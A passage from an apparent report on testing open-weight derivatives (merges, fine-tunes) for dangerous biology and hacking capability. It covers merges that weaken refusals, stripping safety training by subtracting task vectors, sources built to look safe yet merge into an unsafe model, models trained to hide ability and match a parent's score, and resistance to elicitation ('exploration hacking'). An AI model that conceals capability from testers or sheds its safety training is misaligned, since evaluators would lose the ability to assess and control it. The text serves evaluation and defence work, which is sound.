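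No published test appears to have checked whether fine-tuning would restore the 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost. Restoring them might well take little data, because Moonshot made its cuts in the later training, after K3 had already learned a great deal about software, and a fine-tuner could build on the skill that remains. Computing power is the greater obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and training needs more memory still, so the $80 it took to restore a protein model can't be used to estimate the cost. Fine-tuners may also have little reason to try, since the released model already solves 81% of the test's tasks and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solves 85.7%.

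According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing what AI can do in hacking, rather than to make the model harmless. The company argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. These are serious arguments for releasing the model, but they rest on comparisons with what else is available, so they don't settle whether it has crossed a fixed threshold like OpenAI's High level in biology.

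Test results for the parent model, K3, would have given little warning of K3.1 Pro's higher score. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly evaluated K3 after its release in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about three months later, and it scores more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's test. There seems to be no comparable public assessment of K3.1 Pro.

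## Can merging models produce an ability that none of them had?

Without further training, a merged model can do a task that none of its source models could if the task needs two skills that different sources already had. The clearest example is a 2024 merge that solved maths problems in Japanese far better than the Japanese and maths models that went into it. It is less clear whether dangerous skills combine in the same way, because hardly anyone has measured this.

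### Adding up task vectors

Merging treats a skill as a change to the parent model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) named the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its parent a "task vector". A merge multiplies each source model's task vector by a chosen scale and adds the results to the parent's weights.

Imagine a parent with only two weights, (2, 5). Fine-tuning on Japanese changes them to (6, 3), and fine-tuning on maths changes them to (2, 7). The task vectors are therefore (4, −2) and (0, 2). Suppose Japanese depends only on the first weight reaching 6, and the drop in the second weight was a harmless side effect of training. Maths depends on the second weight reaching 7. Adding both task vectors at full strength gives:

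(2, 5) + (4, −2) + (0, 2) = (6, 5)

The merged model keeps the Japanese skill because the first weight has the value that skill requires, but it loses the maths skill because the side effect cancelled the change to the second weight and left it at its starting value. A plain average of the two models would be worse. It scales each task vector by one half, giving (4, 5), which includes only half of the change required for Japanese.

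*Ties-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method to reduce such conflicts. TIES first discards the smaller changes in each task vector. Across eleven fine-tuned models, keeping only the largest 20% of changes gave about the same average performance as keeping all of them. If the remaining changes would move a weight in opposite directions, TIES picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, discarding the smaller change in each model leaves (4, 0) and (0, 2). The merge becomes (6, 7) and keeps both skills. Real conflicts are harder to remove, and they become more common as people merge more models.

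The arithmetic works only if a given weight has roughly the same function in every source model. Two networks trained from scratch can learn the same skill but store it in different places, so averaging their weights can destroy the skill. Models fine-tuned from one parent inherit its layout. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), a survey of the field, therefore lists a shared parent among the conditions for successful merging.

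This rules out adding a DeepSeek model's task vector directly to a Qwen model. But someone can train a Qwen model on DeepSeek's outputs (distillation) to get a Qwen sibling with some of DeepSeek's skill. DeepSeek has released such models itself.

### Maths in Japanese

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged three models, each with 7 billion weights and fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. One was good at Japanese and the other two at maths in English. The team tested them on 250 school-level word problems in Japanese. They counted an answer as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

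| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the parent | 2.0% |
| Shisa Gamma, the Japanese source | 9.6% |
| WizardMath, a maths source | 18.4% |
| Abel, a maths source | 30.0% |
| Merge with standard TIES settings | 4.4% |
| Merge with standard settings for TIES plus DARE | 35.2% |
| Merge with settings found by search | 52.0% |
| The same merge, with extra layers from the Japanese source | 55.2% |

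DARE is another way to reduce conflicts. It deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Most of the improvement came from the search. A program set a scale for how strongly each source model should count and chose how many of its changes to keep, then built the merge and scored it on 1,069 other Japanese maths problems. It used the scores to choose better settings over 1,000 trials. The final scales added up to nearly 2, whereas those in a plain average add up to 1. Fine-tuning the source models on the same 1,069 problems raised the best score only to 43.2%.

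The scoring rule exaggerates the gain in maths, because a maths model that reasoned correctly in English got no credit. The merged model may have been no better at maths than its source models. Its new ability was to solve maths problems while reasoning in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues point to problems that the merged model solved and every source model failed, but the same rule applied to those.

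Combining two models' skills can produce a large gain even if the merged model loses some of each skill. Suppose a task has two parts. One source model gets the first part right 90% of the time and the second part 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, each source completes 18% of the tasks. A merged model that gets each part right 80% of the time completes 64%, more than three times as many, although it is worse than each source at the part that source does best.

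### Hazardous knowledge plus strong reasoning

The same pattern would be alarming if one source model had extensive knowledge of dangerous biology but reasoned badly, while the other was good at planning and using tools but lacked that knowledge. Both could stay below a danger threshold and the merged model could still cross it, even if neither source's developer intended any harm.

The closest harmless test is in *ReasonAny*, where Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to add reasoning to specialised models. In one experiment they merged a Qwen model trained for safety with a sibling trained for long step-by-step reasoning. The safety model scored higher on MMLU, which measures knowledge, and the reasoning model scored higher on the GSM8K maths problems. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and a lower score on it means a safer model.

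| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety source | 69.4 | 71.7 | 0.08 |
| Reasoning source | 87.2 | 52.5 | 0.46 |
| Plain average | 50.4 | 57.3 | 0.31 |
| Added task vectors | 62.2 | 62.1 | 0.40 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 23.1 | 0.02 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 72.7 | 0.08 |

The ordinary methods damaged both skills, and TIES produced a model that could barely answer anything. The team's own method kept nearly all of both. It estimates how sensitive each model's errors are to each weight, then takes the most sensitive weights from the specialist and the least sensitive from the reasoning model, leaving out any weight that falls in both groups. Yang and colleagues report that the method also works for biomedicine and finance. It was much less successful with harder reasoning. On problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition, the reasoning model scored 60.0 and the merged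 model scored 33.3. A merged model might therefore lose much of the benefit on a dangerous task that needed reasoning at that level.

Other studies suggest that merging models often removes specialised knowledge. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) gave small language models different artificial shortcuts for judging film reviews, such as a special word that always signalled a positive review. Averaging six models erased nearly all the shortcuts but slightly improved the models' shared skill of judging reviews. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) found much the same in image models. If hazardous knowledge behaved like those shortcuts, merging would tend to remove it.

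There are reasons not to rely on that. Both studies used weighted averages, which shrink every source's changes. With six equally weighted sources, a change found in only one shrinks to a sixth of its size. The shortcuts were also competing ways to do one task, whereas knowledge and reasoning can support each other. Companies get better results when they plan for merging. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, describes teams training separate expert models and merging them into one that performed nearly as well as the experts across several fields.

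Hobbyists usually have to merge whatever models other people have published. Hitit (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested six merging methods on four open models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each. Only the simplest method, adding task vectors, reliably improved on the parent. Even that method can work poorly when the source models are highly specialised. When *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) added four specialists' task vectors at full strength to a small text-classifying model, the merged model kept 42% of their gains on average and lost 9 points of general accuracy.

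A typical merge is therefore probably disappointing, but people can try hundreds of combinations in the time it takes to fine-tune one model, and upload only the best. For someone seeking a dangerous combination, identifying the best one is harder than making the merges. A program can check a maths answer or test whether attack code works, but it can't easily check laboratory advice.

Merging can also restore general skills that a model lost during fine-tuning. According to *Model Merging* (2026), people often merge a fine-tuned model with its parent for this purpose. One such model had become worse at following instructions after it was fine-tuned on animal sounds. A model trained clumsily on hazardous material might also look harmless because its general skills were damaged, until someone merged it with its parent.

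### What happens to refusals

Models also learn to refuse through training, so merging can weaken or strengthen their refusals. Hammoud and colleagues warned in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that popular merging methods pass on a source's unsafe behaviour along with its expertise. Later results support this. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, adding the task vectors gave a HarmBench score of 0.40, close to that of the less safe source. On a second set of harmful requests, the models made by plain averaging and by adding task vectors both gave more harmful replies than either source.

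Even a small change in the mixture can matter. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged Gemma-3-12B's chat version with the base model it came from, which had no chat or safety training. A merge of nine parts chat model and one part base model followed instructions almost as well as the chat model, scoring about 76% against 77%. But its score on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model avoids producing toxic text, fell from 86.4 to 58.2. The base model scored 43.2, so adding one part base model removed about two thirds of the chat model's improvement. ToxiGen does not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help with weapons, and those refusals may be more or less robust to merging.

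People can use the same arithmetic deliberately, either to preserve a model's safety training or to make a model unsafe. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods for preserving safety training in a merge, and warns that subtracting the task vector for that training can remove it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that someone can prepare source models that each look safe but produce an unsafe model when merged.

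A merged model can have a low rate of harmful replies because it has lost the ability to give useful answers. This is why the TIES merge in the table had the safest HarmBench score. Testers need to check that a merge still works before treating a low rate as evidence that it refuses harmful requests.

### Direct measurements of dangerous knowledge

The Gemma study comes closest to directly measuring dangerous ability in merged language models. It also merged the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and tested both sets of merges on the hazard-related WMDP questions.

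| Model | Base version | Chat version | Highest-scoring merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.2% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.8% | 58.4% | 62.5% |

The study concludes that merging doesn't release dangerous capabilities significantly beyond those of the base model. That is reasonable for gains of about two points, especially as the merges improved by a similar amount on MMLU-Pro, a harder general exam. The gain looks like a slight improvement on exams in general rather than on hazardous subjects in particular.

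The study goes too far in arguing that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The best merges had slightly more knowledge than the base model and were much easier to use. Gemma's base version scored only 19% on the instruction-following test. A merge that follows instructions would give a user more help than a base model with the same knowledge.

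These merges also combined two versions of one model, which had nearly the same knowledge. There appears to be no published test of merging a source that has unusual hazardous knowledge with one that is much better at reasoning or using tools. The Japanese maths results are good evidence that a merge can score high even when each source scores low. But we can infer little from them about how often that would happen with dangerous skills, or how large the gain would be, because word problems are short, easy to score and well covered in the sources' training.

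Testing every source model is therefore not enough, and testing every possible merge in advance is impractical. A hundred siblings can form 4,950 pairs, and each pair can be merged at many scales. Rules triggered by training compute would not help either, since merging uses almost none. Evaluators need to test the merged model itself on tasks that require both skills together. If they tested biology and reasoning separately, the merged model could score slightly below the better source on each exam, and they would miss the gain.

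## How is a derivative tested for dangerous capability?

A tester gives the derivative and its parent the same tasks under the same conditions, keeps refusals from affecting the result, and looks for tasks that only the derivative can do. Testing usually starts with multiple-choice questions, which are quick to run and mark. If the derivative beats its parent on those, or there is another reason to worry, the tester moves on to written laboratory problems and hacking exercises. Experiments with people come closest to measuring real help, but they are slow and expensive, and there seems to be no public example of one on a derivative.

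### Making the comparison fair

A derivative's score on a biology test is informative mainly when compared with its parent's score under the same conditions. If the derivative scores 72% and the parent 60%, the modification has probably added ability or brought out ability the parent already had. If both score 72%, it probably hasn't, though both models could still be above a danger threshold without anyone knowing if the parent wasn't tested well.

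Some derivatives need more than one comparison. For a merge, the tester should run the tests on every source model, since the worrying result is a merge that scores higher than its best source. For a fine-tune of another fine-tune, comparing it with its immediate parent shows what the latest change did, but the original release may be the only ancestor that anyone has tested properly.

The tester can keep refusals from distorting the comparison by removing them from both models, preferably by the same method, because removal can slightly reduce a model's skill. The tester can also use harmless questions that test the same knowledge. Only one of the four main biology tests that Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss drew many refusals.

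Published safety figures often measure something other than dangerous capability. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a large open-weight model, highlights that the model refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure measures compliance, and the report covers biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking in separate sections.

Both models also need the same instructions, tools, number of attempts and time to reason. Wallace and colleagues admit that when they compared gpt-oss with other companies' models, they didn't fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. They therefore probably underestimated what those models could do.

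Web access needs particular care because a model can look up the answers. For the hacking exercises, Wallace and colleagues had another model search for every website that contained solutions and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained the correct answer and most pages that named the exercise.

### Reading an answer from a model that would refuse

Likelihood scoring gets an answer to a multiple-choice question even if the model would refuse in conversation. Before a model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible first token. Suppose "I", the start of "I can't help with that", gets 0.90, and the letters A, B, C and D get 0.01, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01. A user would see a refusal, but the tester compares only the four letters and records B, which has the highest probability of the four.

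The tester can also record the probability the model gives to the correct letter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this probability as the score because it removes the randomness of sampling a single answer. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance of the result by two thirds. If B is correct, however, the raw score here would be only 0.06, mostly because of the refusal. Dividing by the total probability of the four letters gives 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, which is a better measure of what the model knows.

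Likelihood scoring seems to work well for measuring knowledge, since removing the models' refusals hardly changed their scores in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. But the model has to answer without reasoning first, so likelihood scoring can underestimate a model that needs to work through a problem. It also can't measure whether a model can write usable instructions.

### From exam questions to failed experiments

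*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the multiple-choice test that several of the studies above used. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), it was partly a response to earlier tests being private and narrow. Anyone can run WMDP on a derivative in an afternoon, but they can also train a model on the questions.

Tests of laboratory troubleshooting are closer to the help someone with a failed experiment would need. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes problems in virology experiments and asks the model to pick all the correct statements from a list, so guessing works less well than on ordinary multiple choice. Human experts average about 22% on the original version, which includes laboratory photographs. Wallace and colleagues used 101 of the questions that don't need images, because gpt-oss can only read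 text.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Outperforming experts is therefore no longer a useful warning sign on this kind of test. The parent model may already do so by a wide margin, so the tester needs to know whether the derivative performs better than its parent.

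OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that PhD scientists had used themselves and that could not be found online, so that the answers would not be online either. The scientists wrote down each procedure, introduced an error, described what went wrong as a result, and asked for the cause. The questions concentrate on practical details, such as how to break up a tissue sample. After other experts checked the material, the team kept 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve other PhD scientists answered one question per procedure, and OpenAI treats a model score at the 80th percentile of their scores as a warning sign.

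### How large does a gain have to be?

A derivative that scores two points higher than its parent may just have been lucky with the questions. To judge this, testers calculate a margin of error. If both models score about *p* on separate random samples of *n* questions, the 95% margin on the difference between them is:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

WMDP's biology part has 1,273 questions. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models' scores is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,273), or about 3.6 percentage points, so a two-point gain could be due to chance.

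But the tester has given both models the same questions, and can do better by comparing their answers one question at a time. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, show no difference between them. The uncertainty comes from the questions on which only one was right. If *d* is the share of such questions and the overall difference is small, the margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(d / n)

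A derivative usually gives mostly the same answers as its parent, so *d* may be small. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 10% of the 1,273 questions, the margin falls to about 1.7 points.

Suppose the derivative is right and the parent wrong on 80 questions, while the parent is right and the derivative wrong on 48. The derivative has a net gain of 32 questions, or 2.5 points. That gain would count as noise under the first formula, but the second shows that it is unlikely to be luck.

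Small tests are much less precise:

| Test | Margin, separate samples | Margin, paired answers with 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,273 questions, 70% accuracy | 3.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 52 questions, 50% accuracy | 19 points | 9 points |

On a 52-question test, a derivative's score could rise from 50% to 65% and a tester using the first method couldn't rule out chance. The paired method would detect that gain if the models disagreed on only a few questions, but they may well disagree on more than 10% of difficult written problems.

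These margins also make tests look more sensitive than they are. If the true gain equals the margin, the tester will miss it about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the gain that a test will detect 80% of the time, which is about 1.4 times the margin. For the 52-question test, that is roughly 27 points with separate samples and 12 with pairing. Miller's example suggests that a new test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference reliably.

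Asking each question several times and averaging the results helps, because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, on a coding test with 164 problems, combining pairing with averaged answers cuts the standard error, the usual measure of random variation, from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

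TroubleshootingBench has three questions about each procedure, and a model that gets one right will tend to get the other two right. Its 156 questions therefore give a less precise score than 156 unrelated questions would. Miller found that accounting for such groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the 1.7-point margin above, the correct margin would be between 2.8 and 4.3 points.

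The same paper is about changes in models' behaviour rather than dangerous ability, but some of its checks would work equally well here. One is to test a model against itself. If the method reports a gain, it is wrong. Another is to include a model known to have changed, to make sure the test can detect a real difference. The tester should also decide in advance how large a gain would matter. A test that gives a result of "one point better, give or take 19" is too small to show that a derivative is safe.

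Testing many derivatives will produce some false alarms. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 25 of every 1,000 harmless derivatives will appear to have improved by chance. A second test with new questions would clear most of them.

### Judging written answers

Most real help from a model would come as written advice, which is harder to grade than a multiple-choice answer. A common method is to use a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a rubric can badly misjudge chemistry instructions. The rubric they used counted technical keywords, so an answer could include the right terms, get one essential detail wrong and still score well. When they deliberately put mistakes into good answers, the rubric caught only 10.5% of them.

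Anchored comparison judges each answer against reference answers called anchors. A language model first identifies three or four main stages that the anchors have in common. A second model then compares the tested answer with each anchor, stage by stage, on technical accuracy, detail and coherence. It can penalise a serious mistake more heavily than a trivial one, even if nobody listed that mistake in advance. The final score runs from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors don't have to be perfect, because they only provide a fixed point of comparison.

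The team checked both methods against human experts, who saw 120 pairs of answers and chose the more useful one in each.

| Method | Agreement with experts | Planted mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 72% | not tested |
| Keyword rubric | 75% | 10.5% |
| Anchored comparison | 88% | 50.9% |

The rubric was barely better than choosing the longer answer. It also did badly on published, expert-checked procedures for making harmless chemicals, which contained about 40% of its keywords, compared with 82% for answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anchored comparison ranked them more sensibly, scoring the published procedures 4.6 and Claude's answers 2.6.

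This makes anchored comparison a good choice for a derivative whose answers look much like its parent's but contain fewer errors. The tester can score both models against the same anchors. But the method missed about half of the planted mistakes, and the judging model sometimes reports faults or merits that aren't there. The judging model also tends to treat longer answers as more detailed, so Kaunismaa and colleagues had to keep the answers to similar lengths. Otherwise, a derivative trained only to write more could appear more dangerous.

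### Reporting knowledge, refusal and severity separately

A derivative can become more knowledgeable, refuse less or give more usable answers, and a single danger score doesn't show which change occurred. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes a framework that reports them separately. It measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions. It tests defence by having an AI system put the model under increasing pressure over several turns of conversation. It assesses harm by recording how often the model refuses a set of technical questions and how severe the result is when it does answer.

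The knowledge score takes account of how hard each question is. If a model's ability is θ and a question's difficulty is *b*, the framework puts the chance of a correct answer at:

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The 0.25 allows for guessing. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 62.5%, and it approaches 100% as ability rises. Fitting this formula to all of a model's answers gives an estimate of its ability, θ, with a margin of error.

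Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude scored 89.9 out of 100 on defence and DeepSeek scored 60.2. Anyone who looked only at refusals would have thought the two models differed greatly in ability.

Judging a model only by the product of its compliance and severity scores is risky because the product can hide how harmful its answers are. In the harm results, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave no answer to 10.5% of the questions, but its answers had an average severity of 77.1. The products are nearly equal, at 69.6 and 69.0. If two open-weight models had these scores and someone removed their refusals, the second would be clearly more dangerous.

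FUSE does not yet test derivatives. It accessed models through companies' online services, and three Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of conversation turns, probably because of filters in the company's service. FUSE counts an empty response as a successful refusal. A downloaded model has no such filter, so a tester would need to run the weights directly.

The knowledge test is also too general to detect a narrow gain. Only 304 of its 3,773 questions deal specifically with hazards, and the rest cover the background science. If extra training raised a model's accuracy on those 304 from 70% to 90%, its overall accuracy would rise by only 1.6 points. A tester should score the hazard questions separately.

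Three human experts agreed closely with one another on severity, but the AI judge's scores were 18.4 points higher than theirs on average. Its scores put the answers in a broadly similar order, so Jin and colleagues use them only to rank models. A ranking would be enough to show that a derivative's answers are more severe than its parent's, but not that they have crossed a fixed threshold.

### Hacking exercises

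Hacking is easier to test directly, because a program can check whether an attack worked. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program or website and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Wallace and colleagues took exercises from public competitions and sorted most of them by difficulty, from high school to professional. They trained gpt-oss on some of the easier sets, so they didn't report the trained model's scores on those, and they kept the professional set for the final test.

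A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model has to carry out a series of steps on a simulated computer network. In one of OpenAI's five ranges, it has to move between several of an online shop's machines and exploit a different weakness along the way. Ranges test planning and persistence as well as knowledge, although OpenAI's are simpler than a real company's network.

These tests are only useful for comparing two models if their difficulty is right. In August 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues tried scored zero on the ranges unless it received hints. Without hints, the ranges couldn't show which model was better, but adding them can make a test that is too hard usable. Tests can also be too easy. When Jin and colleagues gave three models 75 public multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, all three scored above 98%, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, which dates from 2023.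 A test that easy needs replacing, because a derivative could become far better at hacking without scoring any higher on it.

### Does a better score mean better help?

The largest public experiment on this question found that AI gave novices much less help in a laboratory than its test scores suggested. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers commonly use to deliver genes.

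The main measure was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The experiment had too few successes to show that the models were useless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rate, the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. From the combined results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task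 about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gap. Experts write the questions in benchmarks such as VCT and use the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

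A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), attributes more of the participants' failures to the models. It examined their conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used the right pieces of DNA with the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. Many of the others had received wrong advice on a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The 2026 models examined in the paper no longer made several of these mistakes.

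The results are very different when the whole task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the models' best performance.

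A benchmark gain is therefore a good reason to test a derivative further, but a poor estimate of how much more the derivative would help someone. The link between benchmark scores and real help may be getting stronger as models make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back. Repeating the trial for a derivative would usually be impractical. The original trial needed 153 people and eight weeks to compare AI with no AI, and the difference between a parent and its derivative is likely to be smaller.

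### False alarms and misses

The most obvious cause of a false alarm is training data that contains the test questions. Wallace and colleagues included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in their training data for gpt-oss, so a high score on those questions would have been little evidence of dangerous capability. A hobbyist could accidentally do the same by using a public dataset that contains them. If a derivative gains 15 points on WMDP but nothing on new questions about the same subjects, it has probably memorised answers. This is why some of the best biology tests are private, which also makes them harder for a small fine-tuner to obtain.

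Using the wrong prompt format can hide a capability gain or create the appearance of one. Developers train chat models with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends, and someone who fine-tunes a model may use different ones. A derivative can give poor or garbled answers with the wrong markers, and the tester may conclude that it lacks the knowledge. If the tester makes this mistake with the parent, the derivative will seem to have improved. Testers can check for this problem by giving both models a harmless general exam. If one model does unexpectedly badly on that too, the tester should look for a fault in the set-up before drawing any conclusion about biology.

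Quantisation causes a similar problem. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score by three points, but the tester runs a compressed copy of the derivative to save memory, and compression lowers the score by three points. The derivative will appear no more capable than its uncompressed parent, although anyone who downloads the full version will get the gain. The tester should run both models at the same precision. If the maker has published only a compressed derivative, the tester can compress the parent in the same way.

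Weak elicitation is probably harder to fix. In the hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with hacking. The model misjudged how long its tools would take, ignored hints or abandoned a promising approach too early. A derivative with much better knowledge of software flaws could fail for the same reasons and look no more capable than its parent. Better tools and more attempts can reveal some of this hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues showed with their password-locked models that training on a few good answers can too.

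A dangerous ability is harder to detect when the derivative's maker deliberately hides it. A crude attempt may show in the score. Random guessing on WMDP's biology questions should score between about 23% and 27%, so a model that scores 15% must be identifying many of the correct answers and avoiding them. A more careful maker would train the derivative to match its parent's score. The tester would then have to try to recover any hidden ability through further training, without knowing whether there was any. This may not always work. *Exploration Hacking* investigates whether models can learn to resist the reinforcement learning that a tester might use.

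## Can tests of the original model cover its descendants in advance?

A developer can cover many of a model's descendants in advance by making the most dangerous derivative it can and testing that before release. If that derivative stays below the threshold, derivatives made with less skill, data and compute should too. This argument works well for uncensored copies and hobby projects that appear soon after release. It weakens as people get better training data, better tools and stronger models to learn from. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, the most detailed public test of this kind, left out the obvious case of a biology company that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result.

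### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In a study published on August 5, 2025, Wallace and colleagues applied a method they called malicious fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning systems, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. To simulate this adversary, the team used OpenAI's internal training system.

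The team first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist material, including laboratory procedures in which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. They chose that exercise because, in early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

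The resulting model scored above experts on two of OpenAI's four biology tests and below them on the other two. The expert scores below come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | Expert score | Worst-case gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | about 20% | above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 63% (80th percentile) | above |
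| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 42% (median) | below |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

Most of the improvement came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing, so the experiment is better evidence about releasing existing ability than about adding knowledge. The team used o3 as a reference because OpenAI had already judged it below the High level. The worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse on the other three. The two models averaged about the same on four further tests that the team ran with SecureBio.

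Training barely improved the model's hacking results. The team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, with a command line and a web browser. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints.

The changes that had helped in biology did little for hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The team also tried training gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

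A patient attacker could simply let the model try again and again. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula for the share of exercises solved within *k* attempts:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only ten independent ones. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional exercises. Someone searching a private copy of open-source software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

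OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after this training.

These results are from 2025, and open models have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. Even so, the agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone gave it access. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

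K3's success doesn't show that anyone could now train gpt-oss to do the same, since K3 is a different and much larger model. No one seems to have published a repeat of OpenAI's study using 2026 methods.

### What outside reviewers could check

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. According to OpenAI, they made 22 recommendations in total and the company acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17, while METR's table lists eight as implemented and one more as partly addressed.

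The review improved the study. An early version of ProtocolQA had overstated what models could do, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. The company also added the training material with planted errors after METR asked for data closer to ProtocolQA.

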